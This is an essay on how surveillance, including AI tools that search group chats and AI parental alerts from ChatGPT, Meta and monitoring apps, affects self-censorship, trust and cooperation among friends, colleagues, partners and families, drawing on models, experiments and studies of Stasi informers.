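Daymude and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out how people should respond when someone is more likely to notice what they say. In their model, an authority such as a government, an employer or a platform watches many individuals. Each person has some amount of dissent they would like to express, δ, between 0 and 1. The authority tolerates dissent up to a level τ. If someone expresses an amount a, the authority notices with probability

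ν + (1 − ν) × a

where ν, also between 0 and 1, is its level of surveillance. Strong dissent is therefore easier to notice than mild dissent. Suppose the authority imposes the same penalty, ψ, for anything it notices above τ. Someone who wants to go beyond τ then does best either to say everything they want to or to retreat to τ. They speak out if

β × (δ − τ) > ψ × [ν + (1 − ν) × δ]

where β is their boldness, or how strongly they care about saying what they think. This is essentially Schauer's deterrence theory as a formula.

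Suppose Mei wants to criticise how a club's organisers spend its money. Speaking out is worth β(δ − τ) = 10 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 4 to her, and the penalty if the organisers notice is ψ = 5. If ν is 0.1, they have a 64% chance of noticing, so her expected penalty is 0.64 × 5 = 3.2 and she speaks out. If an AI assistant that reads all the club's chats raises ν to 0.7, the chance of noticing rises to 88% and the expected penalty to 4.4. That is more than speaking out is worth to her, so she limits her criticism to what the organisers tolerate.

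Among people as bold as Mei, those who want to express a level of criticism above 0.45 speak out at first, but after detection improves, only those above 0.65 do. People with mild criticisms and the harshest critics carry on as before, while people between them are silenced. The organisers would therefore hear a more polarised range of opinions than their members hold.

The effect is different if the penalty grows with the offence, as it often does among friends, where a mild complaint may get a cold reply but a cruel one ends the friendship. In this version of the model, people say everything they want to up to a limit, and those who want to go further stop there, so the harshest critics hold back the most. If β is 10, τ is 0.2 and the penalty is 15 for each unit of dissent above τ, raising ν from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the limit from 0.41 to 0.27.

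In the model, the authority incurs costs from dissent and from punishing people, but not from surveillance, so a cheaper assistant matters only if it raises ν. To predict how much a lower price would raise ν, the model would need a term like w, the cost of watching in the model of reporting.

Daymude and colleagues also simulated an authority that tries small changes to its policy and keeps those that leave it better off. In one run with 100,000 people, the authority at first tolerated little dissent, but its surveillance was too limited and its punishments too mild to enforce this. Punishing most of the population would have left it worse off, so it became more tolerant until it allowed all dissent. It then gradually reduced its tolerance and increased surveillance and punishment, and people dissented less with each step. Populations that are more willing to accept punishment early on can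 deter the authority from tightening its policy in this way. A flatmate who monitors three friends has less power than this authority, because she can't punish them without losing their friendship.

The model assumes people know at least roughly how closely the authority is watching. Flatmates who have never heard of an AI plug-in won't hold back because of it, however thoroughly it reads their messages, but people may censor themselves if they wrongly believe a friend's assistant is reading everything. The Snowden studies support this, since people changed their behaviour when they learned of surveillance that was already under way. Publicity about AI assistants could therefore chill speech even in groups where nobody uses one.

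The model also leaves out false accusations, which can weaken deterrence. Suppose the club's assistant has a 10% chance of mistaking a tolerated message from Mei for an attack. If she retreats, she now expects a penalty of 0.5, so speaking out adds only 3.9 to her expected loss. Speaking out is worth 4 to her, so she does it after all. In real life, she might leave the chat instead, but the model doesn't include that option.

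### Applying the results to friends and colleagues

The best evidence on surveillance by governments and companies suggests that knowing about it makes some people hold back, but that the average effect is small. Effects among friends could be larger. The Swiss and Kazakh participants already lived with a good deal of surveillance, and the researchers measured only the effect of an extra reminder. Friends, by contrast, may go from assuming that nobody will reread their chat to knowing that any of them can search all of it.

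Peers also impose different penalties from governments, such as ending a friendship, telling someone's parents or starting a rumour. They can't imprison anyone, but they may be much more likely than a government to react to an ordinary remark. Penney cites the legal scholar Robert Ellickson's research on ranchers in Shasta County, California. When cattle strayed, the ranchers ignored their legal rights and followed local custom, partly because they feared gossip about their families. In a group like that, the threat of gossip can influence people more than the threat of a lawsuit.

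Penalties from strangers can be severe too. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* describes how someone impersonated the novelist Stephanie Feldman on Twitter and provoked months of threats against her. Feldman withdrew from social media and became too frightened to promote a new book online. Readers can infer little about cases like hers from an average effect of a few percentage points.

Governments and peers also care about different topics. Most flatmates don't care who reads about terrorism on Wikipedia, so peer monitoring is more likely to discourage complaints about mutual friends, crude jokes and confessions. Some of that restraint would be ordinary politeness, and a flatmate who stops sending insults hasn't necessarily lost anything worth protecting. The loss is greater if she stops telling her friends that one of them frightens her. Researchers would need to read what people wrote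 to tell these cases apart, since a lower comfort rating or fewer messages could reflect either.

None of these experiments tested how people talk when a friend or colleague can use an AI assistant to search the conversation. Festic and colleagues cite a qualitative study of voice assistants in Dutch homes by Mols, Wang and Pridmore, which is closer in subject but can't measure how much an assistant changes what people say. Researchers could test this directly by recruiting groups of friends who already share a chat and giving half of the groups an assistant that any member can use to search it. With everyone's consent, they could compare messages from before and after to see what people stopped saying, including jokes and complaints. They could also tell some groups that an outsider, such as a landlord, might see the search results. If people held back only in those groups, fear of punishment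 would be the likelier explanation. If they held back just as much when only their friends could search, the wish to fit in would be more likely.

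## How monitoring affects trust between people

People can be careful about what they say without trusting each other any less, as many are around a partner's parents, so whether monitoring damages trust is a separate question from whether it changes speech. The answer may differ for the watcher and the person watched. If Ruth starts checking the café's till after Omar closes up, her trust in him may change, and so may his trust in her. This could happen in at least three ways, which lead to different predictions about what happens if she stops checking.

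### What checking does to Ruth and Omar

Checking can signal distrust. Ruth probably wouldn't count the till if she were sure of Omar, so when he sees her counting, he learns that she isn't. The signal should be stronger when checking takes more effort. Spending an evening counting coins reveals more suspicion than glancing at an AI tool that reconciles the till automatically. By this logic, tools that make checking easy also make it less insulting, because even a fairly trusting person might do it. Not checking becomes a stronger sign of trust, since Ruth can no longer be putting off a tedious job. If she checks and then stops, Omar still knows that she suspected him, so his trust in her should recover slowly. An explanation may help more than ending the checks.

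Constant checking also prevents Omar from showing that he is honest. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 70% chance that he is. An honest Omar never takes money. A dishonest one takes some in half of all months if he thinks nobody is counting, but never when he knows that Ruth is. Suppose too that any theft eventually shows up in the accounts. After three clean months without checks, Ruth should be about 95% sure of him:

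0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5³) ≈ 0.95

If Ruth is 70% sure that Omar is trustworthy when she starts openly checking on him, three months without a problem should leave her no surer. He would have behaved well under the checks whether or not he was trustworthy. Her trust can grow only after she stops checking. Secret checks avoid this problem, which may be part of their appeal. But if Omar discovers them, he learns that Ruth suspected him and that she hid it.

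Finally, the assurance that comes from monitoring can take the place of trust. The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi argued that people in close, stable groups can rely on each other without forming much of a view of anyone's character, because members can see and punish what others do. They then have less reason to trust outsiders, whom nobody is watching. Yamagishi suggested that this was why Japanese people expressed less trust in people in general than Americans did, although the two countries differ in many other ways.

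In the café, Ruth might stop wondering whether Omar is honest because she can find out all she wants to know from the software. The most pessimistic prediction is that if she then cancels the subscription, they could cooperate less than they did before she bought it. Omar may have stopped seeing honesty as his own responsibility, and Ruth would have no judgement of her own about whether to trust him.

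### An experiment on the hidden costs of control

*Distrust* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2004) tested whether people resent control by someone who could have trusted them. The experiment paired 144 students in Zurich. One student in each pair, the giver, had 120 points and could pass any number of them to the other, the recipient, who received double that number. The recipient first chose whether to leave the giver free or require them to pass at least 10 points. Givers said what they would do in each case before they knew which applied. A purely selfish giver would pass 10 points if forced and none otherwise, so a recipient facing selfish givers should always impose the minimum.

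Recipients who imposed control ended up with 24% less, because givers passed on an average of 17.5 points when controlled and 23.0 when free. Control led 25% of givers to give more, mostly because they would otherwise have given little or nothing, and made no difference to 18%. The other 57% gave less, and their average fell from 32.3 points to 18.7.

In a separate version with 72 other students, the experimenters set the same minimum of 10 and the recipient had no say. Givers then passed on 28.7 points on average, compared with 17.5 when the recipient had chosen to impose it, so the minimum itself was not what put them off. Afterwards, 86% of givers in the main experiment agreed that imposing the minimum signalled distrust, though the question used that word. Falk and Kosfeld mention another possibility, that givers took the minimum as a sign that the recipient was selfish and would have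 given nothing in their place.

Control was free in this experiment, so recipients could impose it without strongly suspecting the givers. Most givers still reacted badly, which suggests that people may not forgive AI monitoring just because it takes little effort.

Suspicion was also self-fulfilling. Recipients who imposed the minimum expected 19.4 points on average, while those who didn't expected 25.7, and both groups were roughly right. A suspicious recipient would therefore have had little reason to change her mind, and wouldn't have known that her own decision was part of why she received so little. Falk and Kosfeld compare this to a story told by David Packard, a founder of Hewlett-Packard, about working at General Electric in the 1930s. The company guarded its tool bins so closely that many employees set out to justify its distrust by taking tools, and Packard later kept the bins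 open at Hewlett-Packard.

Later experiments found a weaker effect. In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011) repeated the low and medium minimums from the 2006 journal version of the experiment four times, with 476 participants. They largely confirmed that some people give less when controlled, but this usually did not significantly reduce the benefit of forcing selfish people to give something. Results also vary between countries, and Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) suggest that a country's institutions may affect how its people react to control.

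The original figures help explain why the overall result is so fragile. When a minimum was imposed, givers who resented it gave 13.6 points less, and selfish givers gave 10 more. In a group made up only of these two types, control would raise average giving if fewer than 42% were resentful (10 ÷ 23.6). A modest change in who took part could therefore reverse the conclusion, even if each type reacted exactly as before. A higher minimum would also favour control, because selfish people would have to give more.

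Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also asked participants about imaginary work situations and got answers much like those in the original study. When the researchers paid 228 further participants a flat fee, whatever happened in the game, the losses from control did significantly outweigh the gains. As with imagined surveillance, people seem to react more strongly to control when the choice is hypothetical than when it affects their earnings.

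In the game, the recipient limits what the giver can do but doesn't watch anyone, so it differs from peer monitoring. Falk and Kosfeld cite psychology experiments that are closer to peer monitoring. People in those experiments were often less motivated to do a task in front of an observer or a video camera, especially if they thought the surveillance was meant to control them. The pairs in Zurich also played only once, so the experiment couldn't test whether generosity returns when control ends.

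### Informers in East Germany

The best-known evidence on what happens after monitoring ends comes from East Germany (1949–1990). In the 1980s its secret police, the Stasi, had about 142,000 unofficial informers, a little under 1% of the population. They kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. The Stasi chose its informers and generally turned down volunteers, unlike the Gestapo, which relied on people who came forward.

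East Germans knew that informers existed but not who they were, so even a small number could make everyone a suspect. If 1% of people had been informers, spread at random, someone with 50 friends, colleagues and neighbours would have had about a 39% chance of knowing at least one. Any given person among the 50 was almost certainly not an informer, but there was no safe way to check.

Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, compared East German counties with more and fewer Stasi informers. Because the Stasi may have recruited more heavily where people already distrusted each other, or where the local economy was unusual, they compared neighbouring counties on either side of district borders. Each district's Stasi office decided how to police its own territory, so the density of informers could differ sharply across a border. In most other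 matters, districts only carried out orders from Berlin, so little else should have changed there.

The researchers compared such neighbours, then used only the part of a county's informer density that could be predicted from the rest of its district. This leaves out any reasons the Stasi had for recruiting in that particular county. They also found no significant differences between the neighbours in religion, voting or unemployment in the 1920s and 1930s, before the Stasi existed.

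The researchers used a survey that has interviewed East Germans since June 1990 and matched respondents to the counties where they had lived in 1989. On average, 38 in every 10,000 people were informers who were actively spying, with a standard deviation of 14 across counties.

| Outcome after reunification | Effect of one standard deviation more informers |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | down 0.10 standard deviations |
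| Reciprocity | down 0.18 standard deviations |
| Intention to vote | down 4.5 percentage points |
| Monthly income of people in work | down €84 |
| Share of time unemployed | up 1.4 percentage points |

The survey asked in 2003 and 2008 whether it is better to be careful with strangers before trusting them, and the researchers counted anyone who disagreed as trusting. Because this measure has only two values, an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation on trust is at most five percentage points. The reciprocity score combines people's willingness to return favours with their reluctance to take revenge. Lichter and colleagues interpret its fall as a rise in negative reciprocity, or readiness to retaliate.

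Even a small effect is striking more than a decade after the last Stasi informer stopped reporting. Political interest and engagement were already lower in 1990 to 1992, and the public could not read Stasi files until 1992. The researchers conclude that the damage occurred while the Stasi was active, not when people discovered who had informed on them. This is less certain for trust than for politics, because nobody asked these respondents about trust until 2003. Across outcomes, effects were generally smaller among respondents' children born from 1974 onwards, who had spent less of their lives under surveillance.

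The journal version, by Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), uses the same design and again finds lower trust, lower income and more unemployment where there were more informers. But the result depends heavily on the design. Across all counties, people in places with more informers were slightly more trusting, and the relationship became clearly negative only when the researchers compared neighbours across borders and adjusted for other differences between them. They plausibly argue that the simple comparison is misleading, perhaps because the Stasi sent more informers to places with a stronger civic life.

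D'Acunto, Schnorpfeil and Weber (2022), in *Big Brother Watches You (Even When He's Dead)*, used the same survey, similar records of informers and the same kind of border comparison, but reached partly different conclusions. They found no significant effect on household income or on having a degree. They also write that surveillance was unrelated to trust, although the results in their main text cover only risk-taking, income and education. They did find lasting conformity. People from counties with more informers described themselves as less impulsive and less inquisitive, and were less likely to have taken out loans, which many Germans disapprove of.

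The findings differ on the direction of some effects. D'Acunto and colleagues found that one standard deviation more informers made people 3.7 percentage points less likely to place themselves on the far left or far right, while Lichter and colleagues found weak evidence that more informers made extreme views more common. The two teams used different cutoffs for "extreme", which may explain the difference. On migration, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch reported in an earlier version of their paper (2016) that more people left heavily monitored areas, but the 2019 version found no significant effect, and D'Acunto and colleagues found that fewer people left. The evidence that informers did lasting harm is reasonably good, but the effect sizes in the table are less certain.

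These findings are even harder to apply to consumer AI. Because of a Stasi informer's report, a student could lose a university place or a worker a promotion, and their families often faced consequences too. The Stasi also spread half-true stories to ruin people's reputations and friendships. A flatmate with an AI assistant has no secret police force to act on what she finds. The study also compares people who lived with more informers to people who lived with fewer, and all of them lived under the Stasi.

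Lichter and colleagues think that trust between people matters less in modern state surveillance, which depends more on technology than on informers. But with AI tools for peer monitoring, the person watching is again a friend or colleague. A plug-in that reads a group chat without notifying its members also recreates some of the uncertainty about who is watching. If the East German results carry over at all, they suggest that such a plug-in may reduce trust in people who have never monitored anyone, as well as in the flatmate who installed it.

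### When watching helps people cooperate

Easy monitoring does not by itself destroy cooperation, and people watch each other in many places where cooperation thrives. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals for generations without ruining them. In some Spanish irrigation systems, farmers took water in turns. The farmer waiting by the canal for his turn could see if the one before him kept the gate open too long, and that farmer could see if the next one opened his early. Watching took almost no extra effort because both had to be there anyway.

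In the communities that lasted, the people who used the water or pasture also tended to help make the rules. Those who kept watch were usually users themselves or answered to them, and first-time offenders usually faced only a small penalty. Ostrom's evidence comes from case studies, so it can't establish how much each of these helped the communities last.

Laboratory experiments give a cleaner test of punishment. In a typical public-goods game, four players have $20 each and can put any amount into a shared pot. The experimenter increases the pot by 60% and divides it equally. If everyone puts in all $20, each player ends up with $32. But each dollar returns only 40 cents to the player who contributed it, so someone who keeps her $20 while the others contribute fully ends up with $44. When the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter ran games like this over several rounds, contributions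 dwindled.

Players could then see what each of the others had contributed and pay to reduce anyone's earnings. Suppose each dollar spent on punishment takes $3 from its target. If the three contributors spend $2 each on the free rider, she loses $18 and ends up with $26, less than she would have had by cooperating. With punishment available, contributions rose and stayed much higher, even though players had to pay to punish.

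Players in this game see exactly what each person contributed, whereas an AI assistant searching a chat may misread it and flag a joke as an insult. People can also misuse punishment. When Gächter and other colleagues ran the game in 16 cities around the world, players in some cities often punished those who had contributed most, and in those cities punishment did little to increase cooperation.

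Group lending relies on mutual monitoring. Lenders such as Bangladesh's Grameen Bank made small loans to groups of neighbours who had no collateral. A member who failed to repay could jeopardise the others' future loans, so the neighbours had a reason to watch each other. They could also tell much more easily than a bank whether someone had spent the money on a sewing machine or a wedding.

The economists Xavier Giné and Dean Karlan tested what happens when this pressure eases. A bank in the Philippines stopped holding some of its existing groups liable for members' debts, and repayment did not get worse. If assurance had replaced the borrowers' willingness to repay, more of them should have defaulted. But members still met and made their payments in front of each other, so the monitoring had not stopped completely.

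These studies measure cooperation, not trust. The farmer waiting by the canal may not trust his neighbour at all, and he doesn't need to while he can see the gate. Mutual monitoring can therefore keep the water flowing and still leave people unsure of each other, as Yamagishi's argument would predict. That may be good enough for sharing a canal, but it is a poor basis for friendship, because much of what people want from a friend is to be trusted.

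### What separates the two kinds of case

| Setting | Who made the rules | Do people know who is watching? | Is the watching mutual? | Likely first penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared canal | The farmers | Yes | Yes | A small fine |
| Public-goods game | The experimenters | Yes | Yes | A deduction chosen by other players |
| Group lending | The lender | Yes | Yes | Pressure from neighbours |
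| Stasi informers | The state | No | No | A lost promotion or university place |
| Flatmate's AI assistant | The flatmate | Not unless she tells them | Only if the others use one too | A quarrel, or a complaint to the landlord |

The successful cases differ from East Germany in nearly every respect, so the comparison can't show which difference matters most. Falk and Kosfeld's experiment isolates one of them. Givers readily accepted a minimum set by the experimenters but resented the same minimum when the recipient imposed it. A rule that applies to everyone doesn't imply distrust of anyone in particular. If Ruth and Omar agree from the start that software will reconcile the till every night, whoever closes up, Omar has much less reason to take offence than if Ruth installs it after a bad week.

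Mutual monitoring helps for a related reason. When Omar can also check the nights that Ruth closes, the checks no longer suggest that only one of them might steal, and both are subject to the record they can use. This is only partly true when one person has more power, because an employee who can look up the boss's hours still can't fire the boss.

Keeping the first penalty small matters more when the monitoring makes mistakes. Suppose software checks someone every week and wrongly accuses her in 2% of those checks. Over a year, she has a 65% chance of at least one false accusation (1 − 0.98⁵²). If the first accusation leads only to a question, she can explain and the others can correct the record. If it leads to a complaint to the landlord, about 65% of innocent people would face one within a year.

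Ostrom's farmers had also agreed on what counted as cheating. Flatmates could do the same for rent and cleaning, and a log of who has paid and whose turn it is to clean would let them check on each other, much as the farmers could at the canal. But flatmates haven't promised not to complain about each other, so one who uses an AI assistant to search the chat for complaints is enforcing a rule the others haven't agreed to.

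## Partners, parents and children

Families rarely agree on rules for monitoring the way Ostrom's farmers did. A father doesn't negotiate with a six-year-old before looking at the child's tablet, and many couples learn each other's passcodes without discussing what they may do with them. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (Levy and Schneier, 2020) describes how protections designed to keep out strangers fail against partners, relatives and close friends, who may be acting out of love, jealousy or both.

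### Why privacy is hard to keep at home

Banks and websites often check people's identity by asking for a mother's maiden name or a favourite pet, which a thief has to guess but a husband or sister knows. Sending a code to the account holder's phone may not help if family members can pick up the phone at home. They may also have more time than a burglar to get past a lock. As a child, Schneier opened a padlock at home by trying one combination after another. Trying all 10,000 combinations at three seconds each would take a little over eight hours.

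Families also come across things they weren't looking for. Levy and Schneier mention a governor of Alabama whose texts to his lover turned up on his wife's iPad because the devices were synced. A couple who share a ChatGPT account could accidentally find each other's questions about debt or divorce.

Members of a household rarely have equal power. Whoever pays for the phones or installs the cameras tends to decide what they record, often without asking anyone else. If a teenager refuses to hand over her password, her parents can stop paying for her phone. They can also punish her for what they find without reporting it to anyone, so there is no third party, such as a landlord or manager, who might ask to hear her side.

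Parents also face pressure to monitor their children. Levy and Schneier note that prosecutors have charged mothers with child endangerment for leaving children in a car or a park while running errands or attending job interviews. A parent who fears looking neglectful may see a tracking app as an easy precaution.

### What parents can see

The main tools differ in how much of a child's conversation reaches the parent. ChatGPT's controls pass on the least. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent can link to a teenager's account if the teenager accepts, and can then set quiet hours or switch off features, but can't read any chats. The parent gets an alert if software and then trained reviewers find signs of a serious self-harm concern, or if OpenAI bans the account over conversations about acts of violence. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI tells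 the parent. Unlinking may therefore look like an admission of having something to hide, as silence does in unravelling.

Meta also summarizes what teenagers ask its assistant, Meta AI. Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* explains that parents who supervise a teenager's account see up to ten topics from the past seven days, and that the teenager sees the same list. A question about how to comfort a friend whose brothers ignore him would appear only as "Relationships". The labels are so broad that they can mislead. When a teenager asks about one sub-topic, Meta displays every sub-topic under the same heading, so a question about a sprained ankle could produce an entry that includes substance use and recovery.

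In July 2026 Meta began alerting parents when a teenager's chats suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm. A person reviews every chat that the software flags, and Meta alerts the parent even if the teenager's intent is unclear, according to *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026). Meta reported in *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) that the number of American teenagers under supervision on its apps had more than doubled in a year.

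When Khanmigo, an AI tutor for schoolchildren, flags a conversation, it notifies parents who gave their child access and lets them open the conversation, according to Khan Academy, which runs it. Character.AI, where people chat with fictional characters, introduced a weekly email to parents about their teenager's activity, according to Axios's *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025). Later that year it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with the characters, according to Australia's eSafety Commissioner.

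Dedicated monitoring apps pass on much more. BrightCanary, an app for iPhones and iPads, gives parents full transcripts, AI summaries and alerts. Its basic plan covers what the child types in messaging, search and social media apps, and an upgraded plan adds the texts the child receives, including group chats and deleted texts. The company acknowledges in its *FAQ* that parents may get false alerts. It recommends telling the child about the monitoring, but the app itself gives the child little or no notice.

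| Tool | Summary | Alerts | Text the parent can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | None | Self-harm, eating disorders, or a ban over violence | None |
| Meta AI | Up to ten topics from the past week | Suicide or self-harm | None |
| Bark, another monitoring app | Weekly recap | Many categories, including bullying and depression | A snippet of the conversation |
| BrightCanary | AI summaries of the child's activity | Concerning content, such as drug references | Everything the child types and, on the upgraded plan, texts from others |

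A parent with a full transcript can check whether an alarming sentence was a joke. But the transcript also contains crushes, complaints about the parent and, on BrightCanary's upgraded plan, the confidences of friends whose own parents never agreed to the monitoring. An alert without a transcript keeps all of this private, but it leaves the parent with an accusation and no evidence. The only way to find out more is to ask the child, which may be good. ChatGPT's and Meta's alerts keep a teenager's chat from parents partly by having strangers at the company read it.

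Many parents could already read their children's messages but didn't have the time. Pinwheel's *Quickly Understand Your Child's Text Conversations With Our New AI Tool* promotes a one-click summary to these parents. For their children, the summary may make as much practical difference as if the parents had just gained access to the messages.

### Whether the alerts arrive

A parent who relies on alerts will take silence as good news, so missed cases matter as much as false alarms. In *ChatGPT for Teens*, the nonprofit Common Sense Media describes testing ChatGPT's alerts between July and September 2026, before and after OpenAI launched protections for teenagers that included alerts about eating disorders. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent account, and posed as four teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and the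 testers were explicit about the crisis from the start. No parent account received an alert.

Two older accounts did produce alerts. On one, testers entered 990 prompts over several weeks before the launch. Psychiatrists had judged that 541 of them called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. Two alerts arrived, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. On the second, 251 of 450 prompts called for a crisis resource, and two alerts arrived, both within an hour of testing on those topics. Neither alert included the time of the conversation.

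The headline of Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) makes the second result sound worse than it is, because a parent needs one alert per crisis, not one per prompt. The new accounts are more worrying, but OpenAI responded that linking can take several hours because it checks that it isn't connecting a teenager to the wrong adult. Some test accounts had been linked for less than three hours and some for longer. If only four had been linked long enough, a system that caught half of such crises would still have missed all four about 6% of the time.

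Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a disclosure is. That's plausible, but four alerts on two accounts are weak evidence, especially since those two accounts were paid and the new accounts were free. The test was also designed to find missed crises, so we can't learn much from it about how often an ordinary bad mood sets off an alert.

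### What children tell their parents

Psychologists have found that teenagers whose parents know more about their lives get into less trouble. Many researchers called this knowledge "monitoring" and assumed that parents got it by keeping watch. In 2000, Margaret Kerr and Håkan Stattin tested this assumption with 1,186 fourteen-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents. They asked separately how much the children volunteered, how much the parents asked, and how strictly the parents required children to account for where they went. They found that parents' knowledge came mainly from what their children chose to tell them.

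Children who stay out of trouble may talk more because they have less to hide, so this doesn't prove that talking keeps them out of trouble. But it suggests that parents who want to know more should worry about anything that makes their children say less. In a later study that followed families over time, Kerr, Stattin and William Burk found that children's disclosure predicted what parents would know later, while parents' questions and controls did not.

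In a 2013 study, Skyler Hawk and colleagues followed 497 Dutch adolescents, who were about 13 at the start, and both of their parents for three years. When adolescents felt that their parents invaded their privacy, the parents knew less about them a year later. The adolescents' growing secrecy helped explain this link for mothers but not for fathers.

Some made-up numbers illustrate how this could happen. A girl tells her mother about 60% of her serious problems, and her mother installs an app that detects 30% of them. If the girl keeps talking as before, and the app is equally likely to catch the problems she mentions and those she doesn't, her mother will learn of 72%. If the girl discovers the app and tells her mother about only 40%, her mother will learn of 58%, slightly less than before she installed it. Her mother ends up knowing less whenever the girl tells her about fewer than roughly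 43%. If the app caught more, the girl would have to confide even less before her mother was worse off, but a girl who knows about the app can also move her most private conversations off the phone.

Secrecy could also lead to snooping, because parents snoop when they are worried and a child's secrecy worries them. Hawk and colleagues partly addressed this by measuring intrusion before the later drop in parents' knowledge, but a new group of friends could still have led to both. They also measured intrusion as the adolescents perceived it, and an adolescent with something to hide may regard "Where were you?" as an invasion.

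Studies of monitoring apps have the same problem, but worse. In 2018 Arup Kumar Ghosh and colleagues surveyed 215 pairs of parents and teenagers, and found that teenagers whose parents used such apps reported more trouble with peers and more victimisation online. Because the survey was taken at one time, it can't show whether the apps did harm or parents installed them because their children were already in trouble. Ghosh and colleagues also read 736 reviews that children had posted of 37 online safety apps, and 76% gave one star. Children who felt indifferent or grateful probably didn't write reviews, but the reviewers' complaints about damaged relationships with their parents fit the Dutch findings.

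None of these studies tested AI alerts or topic lists. These tools might do less harm than snooping, because a teenager who can see the same list as her parents has less reason to feel spied on. Meta suggests that parents go through the topics with their child. A trial that randomly assigned families to alerts, full transcripts or nothing could measure how much the children still told their parents.

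### Partners' phones and locations

Adult partners don't have a parent's duty to supervise each other, but checking up on each other is common. In one survey that Levy and Schneier cite, 31% of participants admitted to looking through someone else's phone without permission in the past year. The figure includes friends' and relatives' phones as well as partners', and some participants who had done it presumably denied it.

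The broadcaster NPR surveyed American domestic violence shelters and found that 85% had worked with survivors whose abusers had stalked them using GPS, and 75% with survivors whose abusers had eavesdropped on them remotely. These are shares of shelters, and a shelter counts if it has met a single case. Even if only 1% of survivors had been stalked using GPS, a shelter that had helped 190 people would have an 85% chance of having met at least one of them. The true share of survivors is probably much higher, but this survey doesn't measure it. A more direct measure comes from a British survey, in which 85% of survivors had experienced online abuse as part of a wider pattern.

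Most of this abuse takes little technical skill. Survivors may have shared a password as a sign of trust or under threat, and abusers also use child-tracking apps to monitor their partners. Advocates sometimes advise survivors to leave an abuser's access in place for a while, because an abuser who suddenly loses it may become violent.

These surveys are older than today's AI assistants, so any account of what AI adds is partly guesswork. A jealous man with his girlfriend's password can now ask an assistant to search her messages for signs of cheating instead of reading them all himself, and it may well flag some innocent ones. People also confide in assistants, which creates a new record to search. If a woman asks a chatbot whether her relationship is abusive, or how to leave, her questions are stored in writing, possibly on a device her partner can open. An assistant can also help her gather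 evidence against him, but only if she can use it without him seeing.

Location sharing is harder to judge because many people want it. Levy and Schneier describe partners who like to let each other know when they are heading home, and people who ask friends to follow their progress when they walk alone at night. But a husband may use the same map both to decide when to start dinner and to check whether his wife has been near a certain man's house. She can't tell from the app why he is looking, and he may not be entirely sure of his own reasons.

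Location sharing is safer when both people can see where the other is and either can stop without a quarrel. Teenagers manage this with some skill, letting only certain friends see where they are. Parents usually track their children without sharing their own location. In an older Pew Research Center survey, 16% of parents tracked their teenagers' location by phone, while 48% had looked through their teenagers' call records and texts.

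*Rhythm and Vigilance* (Peacock, Bruun and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "Big Mother" for monitoring that organises people's daily rhythms and may be only occasional. An alert that a child has reached school reveals less than a map a parent can open all day, but for a ten-year-old's walk to school it gives the parent most of the information they need. Someone who can run months of location history through an AI assistant learns much more, such as which evenings a partner regularly spends somewhere unexplained.

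### Choosing one's own watcher

In May 2026 OpenAI introduced a feature that lets the person being monitored choose who is notified. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), any adult with a personal ChatGPT account can nominate one other adult as a "Trusted Contact", who must accept within a week for the feature to take effect. Either person can withdraw later.

Software looks for conversations about self-harm that suggest a serious safety concern. If it finds one, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify their trusted contact, and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the situation, and OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that it may be serious, the contact receives a short message. A sample on OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in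 ChatGPT*, names the user and says they discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern. The contact sees no part of the chat. The help page describes the trigger only as talk of suicide, which is narrower than the self-harm OpenAI mentioned at the launch.

When ChatGPT messages a contact the user has chosen, it avoids much of what makes household monitoring damaging. The user picks the contact in a calm moment, knows when a message may be coming and can speak to the contact first. Choosing someone also shows that the user trusts them. Some people may still confide less in ChatGPT once they have signed up, but they can leave the scheme.

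OpenAI notifies a contact when the user removes them. This makes removal harder for someone whose partner insisted on being the contact, because a controlling partner would learn at once that she had removed him. The notice makes sense between friends, since a friend might otherwise go on thinking they were on call.

### When the danger is real

Alerts about suicide and self-harm can be worth sending even if they are fairly inaccurate. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 linked teenagers, 50 are in serious danger in a given month. If alerts reach the parents of 40 of them, and also go to 1% of the other families, about 100 families will be frightened for no reason and only 29% of alerts will be correct. Most people would accept 100 awkward conversations for the sake of those 40 teenagers. With the same accuracy, alerts about swearing or a secret boyfriend would cause 100 unjustified rows and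 prevent very little harm. Meta's decision to alert parents in ambiguous cases is therefore easier to defend for suicide than for the dozen or so other things monitoring apps look for.

Alerting a parent assumes that the parent will help. Amara, one of the teenagers invented by Common Sense Media, is 14 and lives with an abusive father. She told ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. OpenAI links each teenager to only one parent or guardian at a time. An 18-year-old in Amara's position could nominate an aunt or a friend's mother as a Trusted Contact, but Amara is too young. Letting teenagers name a second adult would help those for whom an alert to a parent is dangerous.

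Grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them, is the strongest case for reading a young child's messages. The adult typically urges the child to keep the relationship secret, so parents can't count on the child to tell them. The child's own messages may also look harmless, since most of the warning signs are in the adult's messages. BrightCanary's basic plan, which records only the child's side, could miss those signs. A tool that catches them also has to record messages from everyone else who writes to the child, nearly all of whom are just friends.

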